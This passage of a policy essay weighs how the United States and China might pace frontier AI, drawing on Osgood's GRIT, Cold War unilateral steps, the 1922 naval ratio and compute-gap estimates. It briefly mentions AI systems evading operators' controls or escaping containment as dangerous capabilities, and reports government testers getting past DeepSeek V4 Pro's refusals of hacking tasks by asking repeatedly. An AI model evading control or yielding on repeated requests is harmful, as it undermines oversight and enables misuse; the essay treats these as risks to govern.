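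On this argument, China would have a strong incentive to agree. It would face the same dangers wherever the AI was built, and inspectors would let it confirm that American companies had slowed down. It would also have fewer secrets to protect than it might seem, because AI companies already leak so much through staff turnover, publications and espionage.

The pledge would bind American companies from the start, but Chinese companies only once Beijing agreed. This is a far larger commitment than the small steps Osgood recommended. If China kept advancing at the usual American pace, each month of a complete American stop would shorten the lead by a month, so a lead of eight months, McGuire's figure, would be gone in eight months. If American companies continued at half speed, it would last sixteen months. The real loss might be smaller, since Chinese companies learn partly by copying American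 models and would have less to copy.

One objection is that the United States would have to slow down before it knew China's intentions. Supporters can reply that it would have slowed down anyway for domestic reasons, so the offer itself requires little extra sacrifice. But Chinese officials would also know this, and would have less reason to read the slowdown as a gesture towards them. The invitation to inspect American laboratories would be more persuasive, because the United States would have no domestic reason to admit Chinese inspectors.

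AI Frontiers suggests that if China refused, Washington could still slow Chinese development through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. But sabotage could start the kind of conflict that the slowdown was supposed to prevent. And if China accepted inspectors because it feared sabotage, its acceptance would mostly be evidence of that fear.

A Chinese refusal would be stronger evidence if American companies were already giving up their lead than if Washington had only made a promise, because Beijing could not easily claim that Washington was trying to preserve that lead. The refusal would not prove that Beijing planned to cheat, since it might refuse in order to protect military secrets.

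### Acting in parallel without conditions

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. His *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would share ways of testing whether a model can, for instance, discover new pathogens or evade human control.

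Some of that knowledge could help a rival build better models. Sheehan would accept that risk when the gain in safety is much larger. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. He would not trade chips for safety measures, because a government that adopted the measures only as a concession would do so half-heartedly. If Chinese officials wanted only chips, he would walk away.

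Writing for Brookings nine days before Sheehan's article appeared, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander endorsed the parallel approach. They explicitly exclude conditional pledges from it, so neither side would test models, add safeguards or restrain development only because the other agreed to. Their model is the 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The governments negotiated when and where to announce it, but each already meant to follow the policy. MacCarthy and Schonander also reject McGuire's aim of using the dialogue to work towards limits on both countries' AI, because they think it should stick to technical exchange.

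Without a pledge, China could refuse only the conversation. If it stayed away, the United States would lose some useful information and warnings but none of its lead. If it took part, American specialists could learn whether the Chinese side has thought seriously about a risk, which Sheehan says often becomes clear in such discussions. That would be better evidence of what Chinese officials fear than most formal offers could provide, though Sheehan admits it doesn't guarantee that they would act.

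However, self-interest supports some safety measures much better than others. A country benefits from testing its models for dangerous capabilities even if its rival does not, but it may not benefit from giving up six months of progress while its rival carries on. Parallel action could therefore make AI safer at a given level of capability without slowing the growth of capability. Sheehan replies that modest goals are a better starting point than unrealistic ones, and he concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case governments would have to adapt quickly. If McGuire is right about the doubling time, they would have to adapt within months.

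American policy in November 2026 combined parts of Sheehan's and McGuire's proposals. Alongside the planned AI dialogue, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne.

### The options side by side

| Option | Whom it binds | What triggers restraint | US cost if China refuses | What a refusal would show |
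|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer for now, with pressure on chips | Nobody | Nothing yet; perhaps a later agreement from a longer lead | None from an offer; AI risks keep growing meanwhile | Nothing, since China has no offer to refuse |
| International halt on superintelligence | Both countries, then others | Both governments join | None of the lead | Very little; most sincere governments might refuse |
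| Coordinated pause by companies | Nobody yet; later, developers near the frontier | A verifiable pause by the other developers | None of the lead | Little about Beijing's intentions, unless it made the decision |
| Joint work on tools for pacing | Nobody | Nothing until the tools exist | Some time and research money | Perhaps only a wish for secrecy |
| Direct question about pacing | Nobody | Nothing; a "yes" leads to more talks | Almost nothing | Unwillingness to bargain now |
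| Domestic slowdown, then mutual audits | US companies first, Chinese ones after agreement | A domestic crisis for the US; acceptance of audits for China | Up to a month of lead for each month of slowdown | Secrecy or a wish to catch up matters more than inspecting US laboratories |
| Parallel action | Each country's companies, under its own rules | Each government's view of its own interests | Lost information and warnings | Little interest in technical exchange |

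Several of these options are compatible. Washington could exchange testing methods, tighten chip controls and ask Beijing about pacing in the same month, although the controls might affect Beijing's answer. Only the domestic slowdown would reduce the US lead before China has replied.

### Facts that would settle the choice

This choice depends more on how soon AI might become dangerous enough to justify a slowdown than on anything Beijing might say. If that is ten years away, McGuire can wait for a longer lead. If it is one or two years away, the pressure may not have time to work, and even a weak conditional offer is better than none.

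The effect of the pressure is also uncertain. McGuire expects tighter controls to more than double the lead. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Chinese companies had ordered few of the advanced Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind". If they are closer than he thinks, American bargaining power will shrink while Washington waits.

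Analysts also disagree about what Chinese leaders fear. McGuire thinks they mostly fear falling behind, while Conner, Murphy and Fritz think a threat to the Party's rule could lead them to negotiate. Technical talks could provide some evidence on this without either side giving up any of its position.

A conditional pledge could work only if each government could detect violations before the other gained much from them, and if Washington had the legal power to hold its own companies to a limit. Without that power, Beijing would be right to doubt that Washington could keep its promise.

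The loss from restraint that begins before China replies depends on the size of the lead. A complete stop of ninety days could use up more than a third of the lead on McGuire's figure of eight months, or half of it on the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025.

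## Taking small first steps alone, and what happened when states tried it

Ninety days is a lot to risk on a rival whose intentions are unclear. Charles Osgood thought a government in that position should start with a much smaller step and build up from there. He set out this strategy, GRIT, most fully in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, when the United States and the Soviet Union were each waiting for the other to make the first concession. Both governments took first steps during the Cold War, and in some cases it later became clear what the other side had really been doing.

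### Osgood's rules

For Osgood, a first step was a peaceful act that the other side could copy. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) gives two of his examples. The United States could withdraw from some foreign bases, or it could make its early warning system work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first.

His book turns the idea into rules, six of which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes at length. In outline, a government following GRIT should:

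- announce publicly that it has a policy of reducing tension, and announce each step before taking it;
- carry out each step on schedule, without waiting for a promise from the other side;
- invite some kind of return, but not insist on one;
- choose steps that the other side can check;
- keep enough forces throughout to deter and resist an attack;
- take larger risks only as the other side responds;
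- continue for a considerable time, even if nothing comes back or trouble breaks out elsewhere;
- answer any attempt to exploit the steps, but in proportion.

He also wanted steps from many fields, including science, culture and economics, and he did not want the opponent to be able to guess the next one before it was announced.

The rule about continuing seems to conflict with the rule about risk. Osgood's solution was to repeat small steps while the opponent stayed silent and take larger ones only if it responded. Matthew Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, explains that the other side may not believe the first gesture, and that further ones make the change of policy impossible to deny. It also helps not to specify what the opponent should do in return, since a suspicious government would probably consider any specific demand excessive.

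GRIT resembles tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies whatever the other side does. According to Bunn and Holloway's *Arms Control without Treaties* (1998), a tit-for-tat player, unlike one using GRIT, does not explain its opening move or ask for anything, and it stops if the other side fails to respond. (This Bunn is George, a former arms control negotiator and Matthew's father.) If Washington opened a laboratory to inspectors and Beijing did nothing, a tit-for-tat player would stop there, while one using GRIT would try another small step. Bunn and Holloway cite quantitative studies that found GRIT much more effective, apparently because a single gesture without a request could not overcome inertia in the rival's bureaucracy.

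GRIT is also easier to exploit. Sarah Bidgood, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, notes that when Osgood restated his criteria in 1980, he put much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first. She also cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a government which behaves well over small matters will do so when the stakes and the temptation are higher. Trivial first steps raise the same problem in Kydd's model, because an insincere government will readily match them.

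### Lindskold's experiments

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested parts of GRIT in the laboratory. In one experiment, 48 people played thirty rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a simulated partner, which cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After the tenth round, some players received a handwritten note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will". Others received a note promising to cooperate, because that was how both would earn the most points. The rest received no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional promise increased it more. The difference was greatest in the last ten rounds, when the partner was easiest to exploit.

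Another experiment, with 96 people, added some retaliation to the conciliatory strategy and varied the order of play. The results supported Lindskold's prediction that GRIT would increase cooperation even among players who chose second and could exploit a cooperative move.

He also examined how strongly to retaliate. Players first imposed penalties on their partner, which retaliated equally, more heavily, more lightly or not at all, and then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Players who had faced equal retaliation cooperated more at first than those who had faced heavier or lighter retaliation, though not significantly more than those who had faced none. The effect soon faded, presumably because the partner kept cooperating even when players exploited its promises. This supports Osgood's rule of responding in proportion, and is a reason not to keep cooperating with someone who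 takes advantage.

These results favour first steps over conditional pledges, but the simulated partner was designed to be sincere. The experiments did not establish whether sincere and insincere players would respond differently. Players who cheated also gained only a few points, a much smaller temptation than the chance to catch up in AI.

### Kennedy's test suspension, 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The pledge gave up little, because neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since the previous December and both could continue testing underground.

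Moscow responded quickly. It stopped jamming Voice of America so that Soviet citizens could hear the speech, and *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed the full text. Within five days, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days, and on 5 August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Further steps followed on military budgets and the production of nuclear material. Moscow also withdrew some 20,000 troops from the two Germanies, and Washington withdrew 14,000.

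The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in a 1967 article, *The Kennedy Experiment*, that the experiment worked faster than Washington wanted. The Soviet government added its own initiatives, and American officials had to reciprocate or spoil the mood. In his account, they let the process stall that autumn because they thought public hopes were too high, West Germany was objecting and an election year was approaching. Matthew Bunn pointed out in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson. Bunn and Holloway attribute the end of the process to Khrushchev's fall from power in October 1964 and the escalation in Vietnam.

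It's uncertain how much Osgood influenced this. The Belfer Center article says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bundy was in a good position to know, and Kennedy may well not have read the book. Bunn and Holloway classify the suspension as conditional because it depended on Soviet restraint. However, it took effect at once, so it was a first step that would end if the Soviets didn't show restraint.

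The Soviet answer showed that Khrushchev wanted a calmer relationship and would accept a partial test ban, but not that either government wanted to end the arms race. Both exploded more bombs underground after the treaty than they had exploded in total before it.

The speech was also less risky than it looked. Kennedy's team had consulted Soviet officials informally beforehand. Kennedy had also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the Cuban settlement, and they were gone by the end of April 1963, so Khrushchev had private evidence that Kennedy kept his word.

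### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985–1987

Washington had already left one large Soviet initiative unanswered. Between 1953 and 1961 Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda, arguing that economic conditions had forced them and that they mattered little in a nuclear age. The economic explanation was partly right, and Khrushchev weakened his case by boasting about Soviet missiles.

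Mikhail Gorbachev met a similar response. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just completed a burst of tests, nobody could verify a ban well enough, and the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable. Instead, it invited Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

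The refusal showed only that the administration then in office wanted to keep testing, though Soviet officials could have taken it as proof that Washington was bent on superiority. The United States stopped testing in 1992, when Congress passed a law restricting tests. Evidence also grew that Gorbachev had been serious. In 1986 his government let American scientists from a private environmental group install seismic monitors near its main test site in Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Union held its last test in 1990.

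Congress could respond to Soviet restraint even when the White House did not. Gorbachev had also continued a Soviet moratorium on testing weapons against satellites. The Reagan administration tested such a weapon in 1985, but Congress then cut off money for these tests on condition that the Soviet Union continued to refrain.

A much larger step finally persuaded Western governments. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut 500,000 troops within two years, whatever NATO did, and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Bunn and Holloway note that the withdrawals went further than the most ambitious proposal NATO had made in fourteen years of talks. A government planning a surprise attack would probably not have withdrawn its tanks, so the step was evidence of Soviet intentions in a way that a pause in testing was not. But Gorbachev lost support because of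 it. Soviet commanders complained that NATO had given too little in return, and many of his conservative critics supported the attempted coup of August 1991.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and American officials feared that Moscow might lose control of thousands of small nuclear weapons stationed outside Russia. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons, remove them from surface ships, and dismantle more than 3,000. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do something similar but did not require it. He could have sent the weapons back if the Soviet response had disappointed him, and unlike a treaty, the move did not need the Senate's approval.

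Gorbachev answered eight days later with a larger withdrawal, which Bunn and Holloway put at more than 10,000 weapons. Both sides also took their bombers off alert. Matthew Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions ever.

Gorbachev's answer showed that he shared Bush's concern about the weapons, but it is unclear how much of the answer Bush caused, because the Soviet army had already begun moving weapons out of the other republics. The answer was also weak evidence about later leaders, since Gorbachev was out of office by the end of the year.

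Neither side had the right to inspect what the other did, so they had no agreed way to settle a dispute over compliance. From 2004, US officials said they were concerned that Russia had not kept all of its promises, while Russian officials maintained that it had. Estimates of Russia's remaining short-range weapons have generally ranged from 1,000 to 2,000, but this does not prove a breach because neither government had promised to give up every such weapon.

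### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

An earlier American step had a much worse outcome. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and confined research to defence. None of this depended on what the Soviet Union did. His advisers thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries might copy the weapons.

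The Soviet government seemed to respond well. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and the treaty entered into force in 1975. At the time, the signature looked like evidence of a shared interest.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its own weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and only in 1992 did President Yeltsin admit that the military had caused the outbreak. Western governments first got a detailed account of the programme from a defector in 1989, about fourteen years after the treaty took effect. The treaty had no system of inspection, and vaccine plants and weapons plants use much of the same equipment. With detection so slow and a penalty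 unlikely, signing suited an insincere government as well as a sincere one.

Soviet scientists may also have misread the American step. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the American programme had continued in secret. Following Osgood's rule of choosing steps the other side can check might have helped, although Soviet leaders might have wanted the weapons anyway.

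The damage to American security was limited because Nixon had given up something the United States did not need. But delaying frontier AI would risk a lead that Bessent considers vital.

### The record of conditional steps

Bunn and Holloway reviewed reciprocal restraint from 1953 to 1997 and concluded that conditional steps had worked best. All but one of the measures that the other side reciprocated between 1957 and 1972 were conditional. By contrast, the players in Lindskold's research responded better to an unconditional promise.

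The two findings may be compatible. Bunn and Holloway mostly examined successes, and leaders may have made more conditional offers because these are easier to defend at home. Without a full count of the offers that failed, nobody can tell whether conditional or unconditional offers succeeded more often. The most important results they describe came from an unconditional step, Gorbachev's troop cuts.

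They also believe that secret talks preceded every successful conditional step taken after the Cuban crisis in the 1960s. Osgood wanted surprise, but telling the other side privately beforehand can make it less likely to mistake a step for propaganda.

### A three-step sequence for AI

*Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (Freeman 2025) argues that the stronger side typically moves first and that both sides should begin with steps that carry little political risk at home. Most of the lower-risk steps on Freeman's lists need only a statement by a leader, which makes them easy to take but also easy to fake. A sequence of AI pledges could begin with steps like these and become more demanding.

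In the illustrative sequence below, American officials would describe the whole plan publicly, tell their Chinese counterparts privately what was coming, and set the date of each step in advance.

| Step | Invited return | Cost to the United States | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report within 30 days of each serious safety incident at the largest American developers, for six months | Similar reports on Chinese developers, in public or through the incident channel | None of the lead; some embarrassment and a few commercial secrets | Withhold details that would help attackers; review after six months |
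| Let outside observers, including Chinese specialists, watch one American training run | Access to one Chinese run, or another form of access that Beijing prefers | Staff time and a risk of espionage | Remove observers who seek protected information; offer no second run to Chinese observers until China has given some access |
| Start no training run larger than any already completed, for 60 days | A similar delay, or other restraint that Washington can check | Up to two months of the lead | Expires on day 60; ends early if China exploits it; extended only if China responds |

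The first step is worth taking even if China never answers, because the reports would help American companies avoid one another's mistakes. But because the step would benefit the United States anyway, Beijing would learn little from it about American intentions. China's answer could be equally uninformative if it consisted of a few reports about minor faults. A report on something embarrassing, such as an AI system that had evaded its operators' controls, would be better evidence of China's intentions, since an insincere government would have more reason to hide such an incident.

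In the second step, observers might see how many chips the run used, when it started and stopped, and how the developer tested the finished model. They would not see the code or the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. As with mutual audits, a Chinese refusal might reflect only secrecy. If Chinese officials agreed, both sides would gain practice in confirming what happens inside a data centre, which they would need to check the third step.

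Only the third step slows anything down. If the lead is eight months, as McGuire estimated, sixty days would use up to a quarter of it. The real loss would probably be smaller, because developers could use the time to run smaller experiments and improve models they had already trained.

Under Osgood's rules, China's silence after the first step would not be a reason to cancel the second, in which Washington gives up little. The third should wait until China has responded to at least one of the first two. If it responded to neither, Washington could offer them again in a different form. Officials would also need to decide beforehand what counts as exploitation. Chinese companies that carried on with runs they had already planned would only be failing to respond. It would be exploitation if an observer stole code, or if China rushed extra chips into a larger run during the sixty days, and Washington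 could then end the delay and withdraw access while continuing the incident reports.

Osgood advised drawing steps from several fields, which a sequence confined to AI would not do. The United States could add a non-AI step from Freeman's list, such as making its surveillance flights near China more routine and predictable. Freeman also warns that Trump's sudden policy changes may make Beijing reluctant to put effort into diplomacy with him. Signed commitments from the companies, with dates, would reduce that reluctance, and Washington would need them anyway if it lacked the legal power to impose the delay.

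Speed may be the hardest problem. If Washington gave Beijing three months to consider each step before starting the next, the sixty-day delay would end about eight months after the first announcement. At the rate McGuire estimated, the hacking capability of AI models would double twice in that time. Shorter intervals would give Beijing less time to decide on a response, so its silence would be weaker evidence that it did not want to respond.

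## Defining equal restraint when the United States is ahead

Washington would invite China to answer the sixty-day delay on larger training runs with a similar one, but "similar" could mean two things. Chinese companies could stay below the largest run any of them has completed, so they would have to hold back too. Or they could stay below the largest American run, which would probably not affect them within sixty days. If Washington meant the first and Beijing announced the second, each could accuse the other of bad faith.

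If two countries had the same compute and equally good models, it would make little difference whether they agreed to stop together, cut by the same proportion or accept the same limit. Once one country is ahead, these options have different results, and each government can choose the one that suits it and call it equal.

### How far ahead the United States is

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, according to an estimate published in May by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer's service. Using an index that combines scores on many tests, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.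 The gap grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed one.

The open-weight figure is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but OpenAI has released some too, and Alibaba keeps its Qwen3-Max closed. Epoch AI compared models by country and found that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The open-weight figure may also be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies do not always release their best models.

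In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, using some private tests, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The model looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the gap in hacking was four to seven months in July 2026. On short tasks, China's GLM-5.2 roughly matched American models released four months earlier, and in long simulated attacks it roughly matched one released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from October, of six to seven months. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and its results don't cover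 skills other than hacking.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, but the sacrifice a pledge requires depends on how long China would need to reach the present American level. The two periods are the same only if progress is steady, and in April 2026 AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in two American models. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Nobody knows how many months of progress that difference represents.

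The gap in compute is much larger. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, a ratio of roughly seven to one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, about an eighth of the world's total, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. But about a million of these are in data centres abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. Without those chips, China's share falls to about 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure. The drafters of a pledge would have to decide whether the chips abroad count as Chinese.

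These totals do not show how much compute either country could use for frontier AI, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other work. The totals also rely on each chip's rated speed. ChinaTalk warns that memory and software matter too, and that Chinese chips may not reach their rated speeds.

Without a pledge, the compute gap will probably grow, partly because export controls limit China's supply, as the Council on Foreign Relations argues. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

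### Six rules applied to the same two countries

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 20, and each could use all of it for one training run. China is six months behind and would stay that far behind without a pledge. Over the next year, American compute would grow to 250 units and Chinese compute to 40. The table shows what six possible rules would do, with the common ceiling set at two levels.

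| Rule | Compute allowed, US and China | Effect on the six-month lead | When China first has to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pause of six months | No large training runs | None | At once |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 and 20 | Little or none | At once |
| Common ceiling of 100 per training run | 100 and 100 | Could disappear | After about 28 months |
| Common ceiling of 10 per training run | 10 and 10 | Could disappear | At once |
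| Cut of 50% | 50 and 10 | Little, unless 10 is too small for a frontier model | At once |
| Same amount of new data-centre power | About 120 and 30 | Probably shrinks slowly | When it has used its allowance |
| Capability threshold that triggers safeguards | No limit | Falls to two months, then recovers if China complies | After nine months |

An equal calendar pause is the simplest rule. Both countries stop large training runs for six months, and the United States is still six months ahead when they start again. Its advantage could grow if companies kept installing chips in the meantime. Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. If American companies started the pause with 100 units of computing power and added 50, while Chinese companies started with 20 and added 5, the American advantage would grow from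 five to one to six to one.

A freeze also preserves the gap. Chinese companies could never use more than a fifth of the compute available to their American rivals, so Beijing could fairly object that the rule made China's inferiority permanent. But the United States would also have a fair claim to be giving up more. Over the first year, it would forgo 150 units of growth to China's 20, and the ratio would stay at five to one instead of rising above six to one.

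A common ceiling at the American level would restrict only the United States at first, although it sounds more equal because both countries accept the same number. If Chinese compute doubled every year, China would need about 28 months to reach the ceiling of 100 units. Its models could catch up much sooner, in as little as six months if American models stopped improving. In practice, catching up would take longer because American companies would keep finding better algorithms.

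Better algorithms also mean that equal compute does not guarantee equal capability. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Moonshot seems to have used only about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI, although the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

A much lower ceiling would make both countries hold back at once. With a limit of 10 units, the largest American run would shrink by 90% and the largest Chinese run by half. Scher and colleagues propose a halt of this kind. Their limit is about one sixty-sixth of the training compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5 and about a sixth of its estimate for Kimi K2.5. American companies would still have more compute in total, which they could use to run more experiments or serve more customers.

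With an equal percentage cut, the United States gives up 50 units and China only 10, but the ratio of their compute does not change. The rule is much harsher on China if frontier models need some minimum amount of compute. If that minimum is 15 units, only American companies can still train such models after the cut.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes limiting new data-centre capacity in gigawatts, partly because large data centres are visible from space. But power is a poor measure of compute. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of power for the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A server of actual H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI expects the site's power to double by early 2028 while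 its compute grows by only about three-quarters.

In the example, American companies get 20 new units from their allowance, and Chinese companies get 10 from the same amount of power. The ratio still falls to four to one because China starts from so little. This calculation assumes that China could obtain enough chips to use its allowance and that American companies did not put newer chips into existing buildings.

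A capability threshold would require developers to stop when a model showed a specified dangerous ability, such as escaping from the computer system meant to contain it. They could resume once they had adequate safeguards. The threshold would not limit how much compute they used. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed checkpoints of this kind, which the China technology analyst Poe Zhao discussed in an interview with The Indian Express.

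Suppose American companies reach the threshold in month three and need to pause for four months to build the safeguards. They resume in month seven with a two-month lead, and China reaches the threshold in month nine. If China also pauses for four months, the American lead returns to six months. If it copies the American safeguards and pauses for only one month, the lead settles at three. If it breaks its promise and does not pause, the lead stays at two. The United States therefore has to pause six months before it learns whether China will.

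The choice of rule also determines what Washington could learn from China's answer. An insincere government would accept a ceiling of 100, because for more than two years it would give up nothing while the United States stood still, whereas a sincere government might well refuse a freeze because it would not want to stay behind forever. The low ceiling is a better test, since China would have to shrink its largest runs immediately, but it would also require the biggest sacrifice from the United States. Washington could instead offer two or three rules and let Beijing choose. Choosing a rule that restricted Chinese companies at once would be better evidence of sincerity than accepting the ceiling of 100.

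Zhao expects Beijing to closely examine the competitive effects of any such proposal. Amodei's essay combined pacing with measures to preserve the American lead, including a ban on chip sales to China, so Chinese officials have reason to suspect that other American proposals have the same purpose.

### The 5:5:3 naval ratio

Governments have agreed to unequal limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan to 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted limits of 175,000 tons each. The American proposal was close to a freeze because it based the ratio on the navies' existing strength.

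The delegates argued about how to measure that strength. The Americans counted ships still under construction in proportion to the work already done, while Japanese experts wanted to leave them out, which would have improved Japan's position. An AI pledge would raise the same question about half-built data centres. Japan asked for 70% of the American limit, which its navy considered the minimum for defending home waters, and got 60%. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan would accept the lower figure.

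Japan accepted partly because its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, believed that it could not win a shipbuilding race against American industry. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted it to scrap. Most importantly, the United States agreed not to build up its bases in the Philippines and Guam. An American fleet would have had to fight far from a major base, so three-fifths of the tonnage brought Japan closer to equality in its own region.

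Many Japanese naval officers still found the ratio humiliating. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits to cruisers and other ships. That November, a nationalist shot the prime minister who had backed it. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. It then asked for a common upper limit for all the major navies. When the other governments refused, its delegates walked out of the talks in January 1936, and the Washington limits expired at the end of that year.

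Katō accepted an inferior position because he expected Japan to fall further behind without a treaty. If McGuire is right that China's leaders still expect to catch up, they have less reason to accept inferiority. An American negotiator could point to the growing gap in compute, or offer something in return, as the United States did with its Pacific bases. Beijing already objects to similar inequality in nuclear weapons, saying that countries with far larger arsenals should cut first.

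Japan's signature was also weak evidence about its later intentions. The government that signed in 1922 seems to have meant to comply, but the officers who hated the ratio gained influence over its successors. An unequal AI pledge could likewise give Chinese opponents of restraint a grievance to use against the leaders who signed it.

### Open-weight and closed models

A pledge could limit releases instead of training, but the same delay would hurt American and Chinese companies in different ways. If neither country's companies released a new frontier model for sixty days, an American company with a closed model would lose sales. It could still use the model internally, including to help build the next one.

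A Chinese company that publishes its weights loses less direct income from a delay, because other people can run its model without paying it. It still gives up users, publicity, outside developers who might have built products on the model, and a chance to undercut American companies. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 at prices well below those of the American models it was challenging, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Equal delays would therefore probably cost American companies more money, while Chinese companies might lose more of their influence abroad.

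A developer's finances could also make a Chinese delay hard to interpret. Zhao notes that companies that need to show investors growth have a reason to release products sooner, while companies whose computing costs exceed their funds may postpone training. A Chinese developer that had run out of money would look much like one honouring a pledge.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and this is the important difference for safety. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, add safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

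A capability threshold that required reliable safeguards could therefore come close to banning open-weight releases of dangerous models. The rule would be worded the same for both countries but would mostly affect Chinese companies. They could offer such models as closed services, though they would have to change their business. A sincere Chinese government might object to this rule without objecting to restraint on training.

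The opposite problem arises if each government promises only to apply its existing rules to new releases. China's binding rules mostly cover companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, and Zhao says that publishing weights may not clearly count as offering a service. A model released this way could then fall outside the Chinese rules even if people all over the world used it.

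### Deciding when restraint ends

A pledge also needs a rule for when both countries can start again. *A bilateral AI pause?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted five questions that Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, put to supporters of a pause. He asked what exact condition the United States and China would have to meet, who would decide that they had met it, and what would happen if only one country thought so.

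Ball also asked how they would keep AI development from moving elsewhere. They might have to impose capital controls to stop American investors paying for chip factories and laboratories in other countries, and revoke the passports of American researchers. Ball pointed out that autocracies commonly use such measures. He also asked whether the agreement would have to include every country that could host large data centres.

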